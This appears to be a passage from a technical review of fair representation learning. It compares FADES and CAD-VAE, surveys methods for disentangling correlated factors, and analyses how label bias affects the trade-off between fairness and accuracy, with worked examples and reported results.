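The FADES supplement reports the effect of removing one loss at a time from a version of the method attached to CLIP, a pretrained model that links images to text. This version was trained on Facet, a fairness benchmark for computer vision. Average accuracy was about 69 per cent with all the losses, 68 per cent without the conditional mutual information loss and 34 per cent without the regularisation loss. The regularisation loss, which keeps z_R from holding too much, therefore mattered far more to average accuracy than the conditional mutual information loss, which gives the method its theoretical basis.

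### CAD-VAE

*CAD-VAE* keeps the four codes of FADES, the two classifiers that take z_R as input, and the total correlation loss. It argues that FADES controls leakage only indirectly, and it replaces FADES's other two penalties.

The first replacement uses two opponent classifiers, one that tries to predict S from z_Y and one that tries to predict Y from z_S. They learn while the encoder stays fixed. The encoder then adjusts to make their predictions as uncertain as possible, by minimising

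$$L_{CMI} = -\big[H(\hat Y|z_S) + H(\hat S|z_Y)\big]$$

The second is a relevance loss, which is meant to make z_R hold the shared information and nothing else:

$$L_{LRI} = -\big[I(\hat Y;Y|z_R) + I(\hat S;S|z_R)\big]$$

The relevance loss keeps z_R from absorbing too much information, but it does not push shared information into z_R. The opponents do that by penalising shared information in the other codes. I(Ŷ;Y|z_R) measures what the prediction reveals about Y beyond what z_R already reveals, so any information about Y in z_R lowers its maximum. The loss is smallest when z_R contains nothing about either attribute and z_Y and z_S contain everything.

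#### A gap in the derivation

*CAD-VAE* presents the opponent loss as a direct way to minimise I(Ŷ;Ŝ|z_R). The argument has three steps:

1. It replaces the prediction Ŝ with the code z_S and treats I(Ŷ;Ŝ|z_R) and I(Ŷ;z_S|z_R) as equal. But Ŝ is computed from z_S and z_R, and a classifier can lose information, so the first quantity may be smaller than the second. This error is harmless, because reducing the larger quantity to zero also reduces the smaller one to zero.
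2. It writes the new quantity as H(Ŷ|z_R) − H(Ŷ|z_S,z_R) and treats the first term as a constant. It is not constant during training, since the encoder that minimises the loss also produces z_R.
3. It replaces −H(Ŷ|z_S,z_R) with −H(Ŷ|z_S), which is never larger. The encoder therefore minimises a lower bound, and pushing down a lower bound need not reduce the quantity above it.

The third step can fail badly. Suppose z_Y and z_S are the same coin toss, z_R is a separate one, and both classifiers predict whether the two tosses match. Then z_S alone doesn't help predict Ŷ, and z_Y alone doesn't help predict Ŝ, so the opponent loss is at its minimum. But Ŷ and Ŝ are always equal, so their mutual information given z_R is one bit, the highest possible.

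The total correlation loss would penalize this case, because z_Y and z_S are identical. If that loss reached its minimum, the codes would be mutually independent, and I(Ŷ;Ŝ|z_R) would be zero even without the opponents.

Since the opponents are not given z_R, their loss instead requires z_Y to carry no information about S across the whole population. Earlier adversarial methods impose the same marginal requirement, which lowers accuracy in the way Zhao and Gordon's theorem implies. The tuning results in the appendix to *CAD-VAE* fit this account. On CelebA, raising the weight of the opponent loss to 5 improved both accuracy and fairness, but raising it further reduced accuracy while fairness continued to improve. *CAD-VAE* suggests that too high a weight removes essential target information from z_Y.

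### Are the trained target codes independent of gender?

Both papers tested their models on CelebA, with smiling as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. After training the encoder, Jang and Wang gave only z_Y to a new three-layer classifier. The appendix to *CAD-VAE* specifies the same input for its model. If z_Y were independent of gender, the parity gap would be zero, regardless of what z_R contained.

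The table gives their results alongside those of three other methods from Jang and Wang's comparison. GVAE trains adversaries to keep unwanted information out of each code, and FairDisCo learns a single code and penalizes its dependence on gender. *CAD-VAE* defines the odds gap as the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
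| FADES | 0.918 | 0.032 | 0.125 |
| CAD-VAE (2025 preprint) | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| GVAE | 0.919 | 0.049 | 0.133 |
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 0.891 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| FairDisCo | 0.839 | 0.074 | 0.051 |

FADES and CAD-VAE have the smallest odds gaps in the table, but their parity gaps are far from zero. To judge the size of the parity gaps, we need the base-rate gap in the labels, which we can estimate from the reported figures. The earlier formula, parity gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR), holds here to within the odds gap. About half the photographs in CelebA show a smile, so TPR − FPR is roughly 2 × accuracy − 1. With the preprint's figures for FADES and CAD-VAE, the base-rate gap comes out between about 0.12 and 0.16.

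FADES's parity gap is therefore at least about four fifths of the gap in the labels. Its target code still depends on gender, roughly as much as smiling itself does. The Flexibly Fair VAE and FairDisCo had much smaller parity gaps but were less accurate. All the methods were tuned for the smallest odds gap, so these results don't show the best parity each could reach.

Adult gives a cleaner comparison because its base-rate gap is known to be about 0.197. FADES had an accuracy of 84.5 per cent and a parity gap of 0.162, while Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network, with a weight of 5, had an accuracy of 83.4 per cent and a gap of 0.032. The networks and data splits differ, but the older method looks much better for a user who wants the code to hide gender.

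#### The revised CAD-VAE results

The conference version of *CAD-VAE*, published in March 2026, gives different results for its own model than the earlier version. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 0.923 to 0.939 and the parity gap fell from 0.112 to 0.065. Accuracy also rose on the other three datasets in the main comparison. However, the odds gaps are the same to three decimal places on all four datasets, and the results of the rival methods did not change.

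The preprint's results are consistent with one another, but the new parity gap looks too small given the rest of the table. With a base-rate gap of at least 0.12, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.939 and an odds gap of 0.021 should have a parity gap of at least about 0.08. Unless the new results come from different test photographs, one of the figures is probably wrong.

### The case for equal error rates

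Defenders of the third code can reply that they do not need parity. Jang and Wang call complete independence from the sensitive attribute "too restrictive", and they tuned every method for equalised odds. Park and colleagues reported parity only in an appendix, arguing that it does not ensure fairness when base rates differ.

The FADES supplement also describes what each code might contain for the smiling task. The target code would hold raised cheeks, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth, the sensitive code would hold baldness and facial structure, and the shared code would hold lipstick and moustaches. A classifier that uses only the features in the target code could recognise smiles accurately without relying on lipstick.

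This aim is sensible, but it differs from the independence promised in the theory. If women in the dataset smile more often than men, raised cheeks are more common among the women, so a code that records cheeks depends on gender. The description instead requires a z_Y that depends on gender only through smiling, which is Funke and colleagues' requirement of independence given Y. The smiling results seem to meet this requirement approximately, since the error rates are nearly equal and the parity gap is close to the gap in the labels.

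The benefit is uneven across other targets. The strongest result for FADES is on blond hair, where Jang and Wang report an odds gap of 0.119, about three quarters lower than GVAE's 0.496. Accuracy is little more than a percentage point lower, at 93.1 per cent against 94.4.

For attractiveness, however, FADES had an accuracy of 76.4 per cent, an odds gap of 0.292 and a parity gap of 0.318. The *CAD-VAE* preprint reports 77.3 per cent, 0.268 and 0.290 for its own model on the same measures. Park and colleagues give the correlation between attractiveness and being male as −0.40, and because both attributes are fairly evenly split in CelebA, the base-rate gap is also about 0.4. When the correlation was this strong, neither model came close to parity or equalised odds, even though their classifiers did not use z_R.

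Both papers make a better case for the third code in image editing. If the user replaces a person's z_S with that of someone of the other gender, a model without a shared code may produce a woman with a moustache. In FADES and CAD-VAE, the user can replace z_S alone or both z_S and z_R, and replacing both also changes make-up and facial hair. Jang and Wang used a standard distance between sets of images to measure how much swapping sensitive codes degraded the pictures. The distance was 1.17 for FADES and 1.41 for the best of three rivals. The user only needs to be able to choose whether moustaches change along with gender, so the dependence can remain. Whether a classifier should use such features in decisions about people is a separate question.

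## The view that separate codes can be learned with information beyond the correlated sample

Suppose an encoder recovers both labels exactly in the earlier example of 100 people, so that z_Y is a person's income class and z_S is their gender. Among those people, the codes share 0.28 bits of information. In a town with 25 people in each combination of gender and income class, the same encoder's codes would share no information.

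Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that models should learn codes that each follow one attribute and are independent wherever the attributes are. Their example is foot length and body height, which rise together in real data, although anyone can imagine a tall person with small feet. Proposition 3.1 does not rule out such codes, because it concerns independence within the correlated sample. But they are hard to find from that sample alone, since other codes may fit it equally well or better. Researchers have therefore given the model extra information, such as a few labels or pairs of related pictures.

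### How correlated factors become entangled

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on pictures whose underlying properties, or factors, they knew exactly. The pictures came from DSprites, from Shapes3D (computer-drawn rooms containing one object) and from MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm). In each collection they made two factors correlate, such as the size of the object and the angle of view. If d is the difference between the two factors after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, they drew each combination with a probability proportional to

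$$e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

A smaller σ keeps the factors closer to a straight line, which strengthens their correlation. If the factors vary smoothly, σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 give correlations of roughly 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. Of the models, 2,880 were VAEs trained without labels, and the rest were used to test a remedy.

When the correlation was strong, the VAEs typically spread both factors over two numbers in the code. One number followed the line, so that size and angle grew together, and the other recorded the deviation from it. Träuble and colleagues measured how heavily the predictions of two factors relied on the same numbers. A higher score means that the pair is harder to separate:

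| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and angle of view | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| DSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The other pairs typically scored about 0.09 on Shapes3D, 0.13 on DSprites and 0.16 on MPI3D. The effect is therefore large on Shapes3D but small on the other two, where the VAEs mixed factors somewhat even without a correlation.

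Their Proposition 1 explains why a VAE would do this. Under the prior, the numbers in the code are independent. If each number encoded one factor, the model would generate small objects seen from wide angles far more often than they appear in the training data, and would fit the data less well. A VAE with such a prior can therefore reach the best possible fit to correlated data only with entangled codes. It also follows from their proof that, when a picture determines its factors, separate codes lower the average log-likelihood by at least I(c₁;c₂), the same quantity that appears in the impossibility proof.

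Träuble and colleagues then tested a fairness task, in which a classifier predicts one factor of the correlated pair and the other counts as sensitive. Unfairness, which they measured with a variant of demographic parity, rose as the correlation grew stronger. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all the factors, showed no clear trend, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the rise in unfairness.

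### Correcting a trained encoder with a few labels

The entangled codes still contained both factors. One model could even reconstruct scenes with combinations of size and angle that were practically absent from its training data. This suggested a simple repair, which was to find the two numbers in the code that best predict the correlated factors, fit a linear regression from them to the factors' true values, and replace them with the regression's output.

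On Shapes3D at the strongest correlation, 100 labelled pictures reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels it was still 0.15, about twice the score of the other pairs, so the remaining entanglement did not come from a shortage of labels. At a weaker correlation (σ = 0.4), 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to that of the other pairs.

The regression fails if the correlated factors are spread over more than two numbers, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour. For those cases Träuble and colleagues used a small neural network and 1,000 labels. The score fell from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and angle. They drew the labels from a sample in which the factors did not correlate, so the labelled examples included many of the combinations that the training data lacked.

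### Training on pairs

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) introduced a method that learns from pairs of pictures that share some factors and differ in others. It needs no labels, not even for which factors each pair shares. Successive frames from a video of a moving robot arm are a natural source of such pairs.

In the version that Träuble and colleagues tested, exactly one factor differs within each pair. The encoder processes both pictures, and the program finds the number that differs most between the two codes. It leaves that number unchanged in each code and averages each of the others across the pair. The decoder then has to rebuild each picture from these adjusted codes. Suppose the codes record the sum and the difference of size and angle. A change in size alone alters both numbers, but the program lets only one of them differ, so the decoder cannot rebuild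 both pictures accurately. The decoder can rebuild them accurately if one number records size and another records angle.

The pairs preserved the correlation. When a pair differed in size, Träuble and colleagues drew the new size from those common at the pair's angle, so the change was usually small. Even so, the 360 models trained this way on Shapes3D separated the factors much better, often perfectly, at every strength of correlation. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs in which the experimenters could change a factor more freely, gave similar results.

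Unfairness also fell sharply, occasionally to zero. But on correlated data, accurate predictions from such codes would still have a parity gap close to the base-rate gap.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, developed a theory of when such pairs, partial labels or rankings guarantee separation. For data about people, the main obstacle is obtaining the pairs. Two photographs can show the same person smiling and not smiling, but Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to change someone's sex or race while keeping everything else the same. They supplied pairs throughout training, so their results do not show how few would be enough.

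### Requiring only that every combination can occur

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replace the requirement that codes be independent with a weaker one, that their support be factorised. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur, and it is factorised if every value of one code can occur with every value of the other. Independent codes always meet this requirement, but strongly correlated codes can meet it too. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

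In the 100-person example, let Y be 1 for a high income and S be 1 for a man. The table compares three pairs of codes, each of which preserves all the information about both attributes:

| Codes | Correlation | Combinations that occur | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and S | 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Y + S and Y − S | 0 | 4 of 9 | 1 |
| Y and whether Y = S | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The largest gap is the greatest distance from any missing combination to the nearest one that occurs. In the second row, for example, a sum of 0 never occurs with a difference of 1, and the nearest combination that does occur is one unit away. These codes resemble those the VAEs learned from correlated data. Penalizing correlation would favor them over the true attributes, while penalizing the gap rules them out.

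The third row shows a limit of the requirement. Whether Y equals S is independent of income, since 80 per cent of people in each income class follow the common pattern, and all four combinations of the two occur. But this code reveals gender only to someone who also knows the income class. For yes-or-no attributes, factorised support therefore cannot identify the right codes without labels or some other restriction. Roth and colleagues rely on the built-in tendencies of encoders and decoders to choose among the remaining possibilities.

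Their training penalty computes the gap, known as the Hausdorff distance, for every pair of numbers in the code:

$$\sum_{i<j}\ \max_{a,b}\ \min_{n}\ \left\lVert (a,b) - \left(z_i^{(n)}, z_j^{(n)}\right)\right\rVert$$

Here a and b run over all the values of the i-th and j-th numbers in a batch, and n runs over the pictures in it. The model must also rebuild its input, because otherwise it could remove every gap by giving all pictures the same code. Roth and colleagues compare only two numbers at a time, since a dataset of realistic size cannot contain every combination of values for ten numbers. In their tests, comparing pairs also worked better than sampling combinations of the whole code.

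They trained more than 20,000 models and scored them on uncorrelated test pictures. The score is 100 when each number in the code helps to predict only one factor. These are the median results on Shapes3D for a β-VAE, which puts an adjustable weight on the usual prior penalty:

| Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with the support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of factors (σ = 0.1) | 71.6 | 80.9 |
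| Two pairs (σ = 0.1) | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs (σ = 0.1) | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor with all the others (σ = 0.2) | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty helped in every row, but the score still fell by almost half between no correlation and three correlated pairs. One likely reason is that the assumption barely holds in these data. At σ = 0.1, the most extreme mismatch of two factors is e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as a match, so no real training set would contain it. The penalty then pushes the codes to fill a rectangle even though the true factors lie in a narrow band.

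Scores were much lower on the other collections. With one correlated pair, the penalty raised the score from 9.5 to 19.7 on DSprites and from 20.5 to 28.4 on MPI3D. Roth and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Shapes3D codes, and the penalty helped most when the correlation changed most between training and test data.

A later method did better on the same kind of correlated Shapes3D data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) mixes parts of the codes of different pictures and requires the result to decode to a valid picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.837 without correlation and 0.801 with three correlated pairs, but each setting had only three training runs.

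Small differences in these scores deserve caution. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) tested common measures on codes whose quality was known. When the factors were strongly dependent, several measures gave perfectly separated codes less than the maximum score. The type of score that Roth and colleagues used did so even when the factors were independent.

### When the right codes are the only solution

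Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as their order or units. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) proved in Theorem 4 of *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that correlated factors are identifiable if each factor has a limited range, any two factors can take every combination of their values (factorised support), and the input is a polynomial function of the factors.

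The proof uses the polynomial assumption to show that the learned codes can differ from the true factors only by a linear transformation and a shift. The possible values of two factors fill a rectangle, or at least reach all its edges, and a linear transformation turns the rectangle into a parallelogram. The codes have factorised support only if this parallelogram is a rectangle with its sides along the axes, which means that each code depends on only one factor.

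Ahuja and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by correlating the learned codes with the true factors. The average correlation was 91 to 99 out of 100 when the factors were uniform and independent, and they also report high values for correlated uniform factors. The average was only 59 to 73 when the value of one factor restricted the range of another.

The guarantee does not extend to every smooth relation between factors and images. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) lists Roth and colleagues' method as having no identifiability proof in that general setting. Even in a linear test, *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) found that the Hausdorff penalty recovered the factors only up to a rotation and a shear.

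Barin Pacela and colleagues instead rely on cliffs, which are values of a factor where its density jumps regardless of the other factors. For example, if a police force has a minimum height, the number of recruits drops to zero below it, whatever their weight. Smooth distortions preserve these jumps, so a model can search for codes in which the jumps line up with the axes. This works even if the factors correlate and some combinations are missing, but the theory recovers only the interval between cliffs in which a factor lies, not its exact value.

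Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, allow more general relations than polynomials but restrict how each factor affects the picture. At every point, a small change in one factor must alter the picture in a direction at right angles to the effect of any other factor. This condition is not enough by itself, because different descriptions of the same picture can meet it. For example, the position of a ball on a field can be given by two distances along the sides or by an angle and a distance from the centre, and both meet the condition. Simon and colleagues therefore also require that every combination of values can occur. On a rectangular field, this rules out the angle and distance from the centre, because the greatest distance is possible only towards a corner.

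They proved that correlated factors are identifiable without labels under these conditions and some technical ones. They then trained 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary models fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Models with the right-angle condition often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about equally well whether the factors were dependent or independent.

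The framework of Matthes and colleagues relies on how the factors affect the image. Each factor must be able to vary freely around any observed point, but not every combination has to occur. In the strictest version, no pixel may depend on more than one factor, which excludes shadows and reflections. A portrait would not qualify because gender and smiling both affect the pixels around the mouth. Weaker versions allow some overlap, but Matthes and colleagues found in experiments that training became more likely to settle on a poor solution as the overlap grew.

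Extra data can replace assumptions about the support. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, in the polynomial case, one additional dataset per factor is enough if the factor keeps a fixed value throughout that dataset. An experimenter can create such a dataset or select it from existing pictures, for instance by keeping only those with a certain background colour. On synthetic polynomial data, recovery rose to between 95 and 100. On drawings of two balls, one dataset per factor gave 33 to 43, five gave 77 to 88, and more than five brought little further improvement.

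### Combinations that never occur

Codes that recover both attributes exactly can have factorised support only if the attributes do too. The original conflict therefore returns when a combination of attribute values is missing from the data. Suppose the 100-person example contained no low-income men. Exact codes would never represent that combination, and the encoder could fill the gap only by making at least one code less accurate.

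Rare combinations can cause the same problem during training, because the program computes the penalty one batch at a time. A combination that makes up 1 per cent of the data is missing from about half of all batches of 64 pictures, and in those batches the program penalises the correct codes.

In the most extreme correlation, every man has a high income and every woman a low one, so the labels don't distinguish gender from income. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) separates this case, where the other factors determine a factor, from ordinary correlation, where each factor can still vary on its own.

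Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*, fill the gaps with unlabelled data. In their example, the labelled pictures show the digit 2 only in purple and the digit 4 only in green or red, so a classifier could learn colour instead of shape. A further set of pictures contains every combination of digit and colour but has no labels. Their model splits its representation into a class code and a subgroup code, here for digit and colour, and learns as follows:

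1. A clustering algorithm sorts the unlabelled pictures into likely combinations of digit and colour.
2. The program assembles small groups of pictures from each dataset. The unlabelled groups contain all the combinations equally often. In the labelled groups, pictures of the same digit in an available colour stand in for the missing ones.
3. A discriminator tries to tell from the class codes which dataset a group came from, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

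Purple 4s occur only in the unlabelled data, so the encoder can hide which dataset a group came from only by giving them the same class codes as green and red 4s. Kehrenberg and colleagues prove that if the match is perfect, the class code contains no information about the subgroup within any class that lacked some subgroups in the labelled data, which is a form of independence given Y. Without balancing, the encoder could instead hide the source by discarding information about the digit, but in their experiments the method still outperformed the competing methods when the unlabelled groups were not balanced.

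### From drawn scenes to people

Träuble and colleagues tested both of their remedies only on Shapes3D and left high-resolution pictures to future work. Faces differ from Shapes3D scenes in ways that matter to the theory. The identifiability proofs of Ahuja and colleagues and of Simon and colleagues concern factors that vary continuously, whereas most datasets record gender as one of two values. A moustache also changes both how masculine and how attractive raters find a face, so the two attributes do not change the picture in separate directions.

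Gender labels for photographs are easy to obtain, unlike matched pairs, but which photographs are labelled may matter more than how many. In Funke and colleagues' CelebA experiment, training on labels alone still left frequent errors on the rare combinations. A small labelled set in which all four combinations are equally common would be closer to the set Träuble and colleagues used for their neural-network correction, but building it requires finding enough photographs of the rare combinations.

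## Whether accuracy is judged on the biased data or on unbiased data

The accuracy losses described so far were all measured against a dataset's labels. If those labels are wrong more often for one group, a model's measured accuracy can fall when its predictions improve. So how much accuracy a model loses by keeping an independent code depends partly on whether the labels are correct.

### Hidden repayments

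Suppose a bank has lent money to 200 men and 100 women. Half of each group have a strong credit file. Whatever their gender, 80 per cent of people with strong files repaid, and 20 per cent of people with weak files did. The bank's records are correct for men but mark half of the women who repaid as defaulters:

| Borrowers | Actually repaid | Recorded as repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men with strong files | 80 | 80 |
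| 100 men with weak files | 20 | 20 |
| 50 women with strong files | 40 | 20 |
| 50 women with weak files | 10 | 5 |

A model that minimises errors on these records approves the men with strong files and refuses every woman, because only 20 of the 50 women with strong files are recorded as having repaid. If the model must satisfy demographic parity, it does best by approving everyone with a strong file, which is also the best rule for the true outcomes. The table gives the rule with the fewest recorded errors under each constraint. Equal opportunity is a weaker form of equalised odds that requires only the true-positive rates to match.

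| Constraint | Errors on the records | Errors on the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 90 |
| Demographic parity | 75 | 60 |
| Equal opportunity | 75 | 60 |
| Equalised odds | 95 | 80 |

With parity, the bank's model makes ten more errors when judged against the records, but thirty fewer when judged against the correct labels. Equalised odds does less well because the wrong labels distort the false-positive rates. If the model approves everyone with a strong file, the recorded false-positive rate is 20 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. Equalised odds doesn't allow that gap, so the model has to make worse decisions about men.

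The impossibility result applies to recorded repayment but not to actual repayment. Recorded repayment shares about 0.04 bits of information with gender, so exact codes for the two cannot be independent. Exact codes for actual repayment and gender can be independent, because actual repayment shares no information with gender.

Suppose instead that the records are correct and only 40 per cent of women with strong files repay. The model receives the same data and learns the same rules, but this time parity does cause ten more mistakes.

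### When a constraint recovers the right rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved when a fairness constraint will find the right rule despite biased training data. In their model, the best rule accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong about a randomly chosen fraction η of people in each. The disadvantaged group is a fraction r of the population. Its data are faulty in two ways: only a fraction β₊ of its true positives and β₋ of its true negatives reach the dataset, and a fraction ν of the remaining positives have the wrong label. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the most accurate rule on the biased data, among those that satisfy equal opportunity, is the right one if

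$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_-\big] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_- - \eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big] > 0$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The faults affect true positives at random, so they don't change the share of recorded positives that the right rule accepts. It therefore still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data.
2. Any other rule that satisfies the constraint may wrongly accept some people and wrongly reject others. Reducing both kinds of disagreement with the right rule together, until one is gone, keeps the true-positive rate fixed and doesn't increase recorded errors.
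3. The recorded error of the remaining candidates changes linearly between the right rule and one of two extremes, accepting nobody or accepting everybody. The first inequality ensures that the right rule beats accepting nobody, and the second that it beats accepting everybody.

The advantaged group's data are correct, so errors on them count against the extremes. In the bank example, refusing all women would require refusing all men too, which would add 60 errors among the men. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the conditions hold for any amount of bias in the model.

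Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also studied demographic parity, the constraint that an independent target code imposes. If wrong labels are the only fault, their condition for parity simplifies to

$$1-2\eta > 2r\nu(1-\eta)$$

Equal opportunity has the same condition in this case. Parity doesn't depend on the labels, and the right rule accepts the same share of both groups however wrong the labels are, although Blum and Stangl had written that parity was inadequate for mislabelled data.

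Parity fails when records are missing. In an example from Blum and Stangl, half of the men and half of the women are qualified, the best rule identifies them perfectly, and half of the qualified women are missing from the data. Of every 100 women, 25 qualified and 50 unqualified ones remain. The best rule accepts half of the men in the sample but only a third of the women, which violates parity. To restore parity without rejecting qualified men, the model would have to accept a quarter of the unqualified women. This example contradicts Sharma and Deshpande's theorem for parity, which also covers missing records.

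Equalised odds can recover the right rule when positives are missing but not when they are mislabelled. Giving more weight to the remaining positives works for either fault alone but can fail when both occur together.

These guarantees require both groups to have the same true base rate. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for some settings, such as crimes that two groups are thought to commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group far more often. The errors must also be random. If the bank mislabels mainly women with weak files, the right rule no longer has equal true-positive rates across groups on the recorded labels, and an equal opportunity constraint may exclude it.

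### Simulated bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the idea in simulations in *Unlocking Fairness*. They observed that researchers often blame biased labels for unfair models, then measure accuracy against the same labels. In the simulations, they knew the correct labels and made them independent of the sensitive attribute, then added bias to the labels used to train the models.

The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on the biased labels, as earlier studies had found. On the correct labels, they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. This result does not follow simply from the assumption that the correct labels are fair, though Wick and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem to. A classifier that guesses at random is also fair, so fairness alone does not guarantee accuracy.

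They then kept the label bias at 20 per cent and removed positive examples of one group from the training data. Two fairness methods that relied on statistics from the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, as one would expect from the example of the missing women. A third method remained fair and was still more accurate than ordinary training. It penalised the difference between the groups' average predictions on a separate, unlabelled sample of people who had not gone through the skewed selection.

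That set has to represent the population fairly. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, called this assumption a critical limitation and said it was not obvious how to collect such data. Favier and colleagues later re-examined the results and pointed out that one method, which reweights training examples, corrected the selection bias but not the label bias.

In the most informative test, Wick and colleagues treated the re-arrest labels in COMPAS as correct and added simulated bias. When the added bias was small, enforcing parity reduced accuracy on the original labels, because re-arrest rates in those labels differ between the groups. Once the bias was large enough, enforcing parity improved accuracy. Parity can therefore improve accuracy even when the groups really differ, because the training labels may exaggerate the difference.

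Wrong labels may also matter more than under-representation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that flipping some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative harmed fairness considerably more than under-representing the group did. Flipping even one positive label in five could have a sizeable effect.

### Ideal distributions

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) make a more general claim in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They assume that the labels are correct but the features describe one group less clearly. Their Theorem 2 states that there is always an ideal distribution of the features on which a fair rule is also the most accurate.

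Their example uses exam scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4. If half of each group are qualified, the best pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. These pass marks wrongly reject 2.3 per cent of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7 per cent in the other.

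Lowering the second pass mark to 2 equalises these rates but raises the group's overall error from 6.7 to 9.1 per cent. In the ideal distribution, the group's unqualified members would average 0 instead of 1, and a pass mark of 2 would give the lowest error rate, 2.3 per cent.

However, an ideal distribution can exist mathematically without describing any real people. The construction works whether the difference in scores comes from an unfair exam or from a real difference between the groups. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, several ideal distributions may fit the same data. The theorem therefore shows that a trade-off on the observed data need not exist on other data, but it does not establish which data to use for evaluation.

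Their third theorem, which has more practical value, shows that an extra feature makes a group's qualified and unqualified members easier to tell apart exactly when it adds information about the target. In the example, a second exam whose averages differ by 1 would lower the disadvantaged group's minimum possible error from 6.7 to 5.7 per cent. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, also cites research that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data.

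### When the difference is real

Suppose a disease affects 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, and a shadow appears on the scans of 80 per cent of sick people and 20 per cent of healthy people. A man with the shadow has a 63 per cent chance of having the disease, and a woman with it has a 31 per cent chance. If there are as many men as women, a model that uses only the shadow will estimate a 50 per cent chance for both, which is too low for the man and too high for the woman.

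An independent code would lose even more accuracy. The shadow itself appears on 38 per cent of men's scans and 26 per cent of women's, so a code that records it accurately depends on sex. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error then applies even when accuracy is judged against correct diagnoses, so some patients would be misdiagnosed.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Charles Jones and colleagues examine such cases by dividing the input into features caused by the disease and features caused by the sensitive attribute. They call a dataset unbiased if the second set adds no information about the label once the first is known. Three of the differences described earlier can make a dataset biased in this sense: one group may have the disease more often (prevalence), show it differently (presentation) or receive different labels for it (annotation).

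The disease in the example would therefore make a dataset "biased" even if every diagnosis were correct. Jones and colleagues assume in their analysis that the disparities are spurious, but they say that prevalence and presentation may legitimately differ between groups.

#### The limit on similar test data

Under their Proposition 4.8, an independent representation cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. It is effective if it removes sensitive information that an ordinary model would have kept, and harmless if it loses no information about the target. An ordinary model would keep sensitive information only if it helped to predict the label in training, so removing it would lose information that is also useful in testing.

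Lemma 4.2, one step in the proof, is too strong. It states that an independent representation cannot use any feature caused by the sensitive attribute, but the three-valued code for Adult uses gender in order to hide it. The proposition itself also has exceptions. For example, suppose a disease is equally common in both sexes and appears as a dark patch in men and a light patch in women. An ordinary model might store both the shade and the patient's sex. A code that combines them into "sick" or "healthy" is independent of sex and loses no information about the disease.

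The practical warning still applies. With unlimited data, removing information cannot make the best possible predictions more accurate on the same distribution. A benchmark that randomly splits one dataset into training and test sets cannot show the gain in accuracy on correct labels that the bank example describes.

#### Experiments on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, with eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased. To create biased training sets, they either blurred the images of half the sick patients in one group, removed those patients, or labelled them healthy. In 660 training runs, they compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods, one that aimed for marginal independence and one that aimed for independence given the diagnosis.

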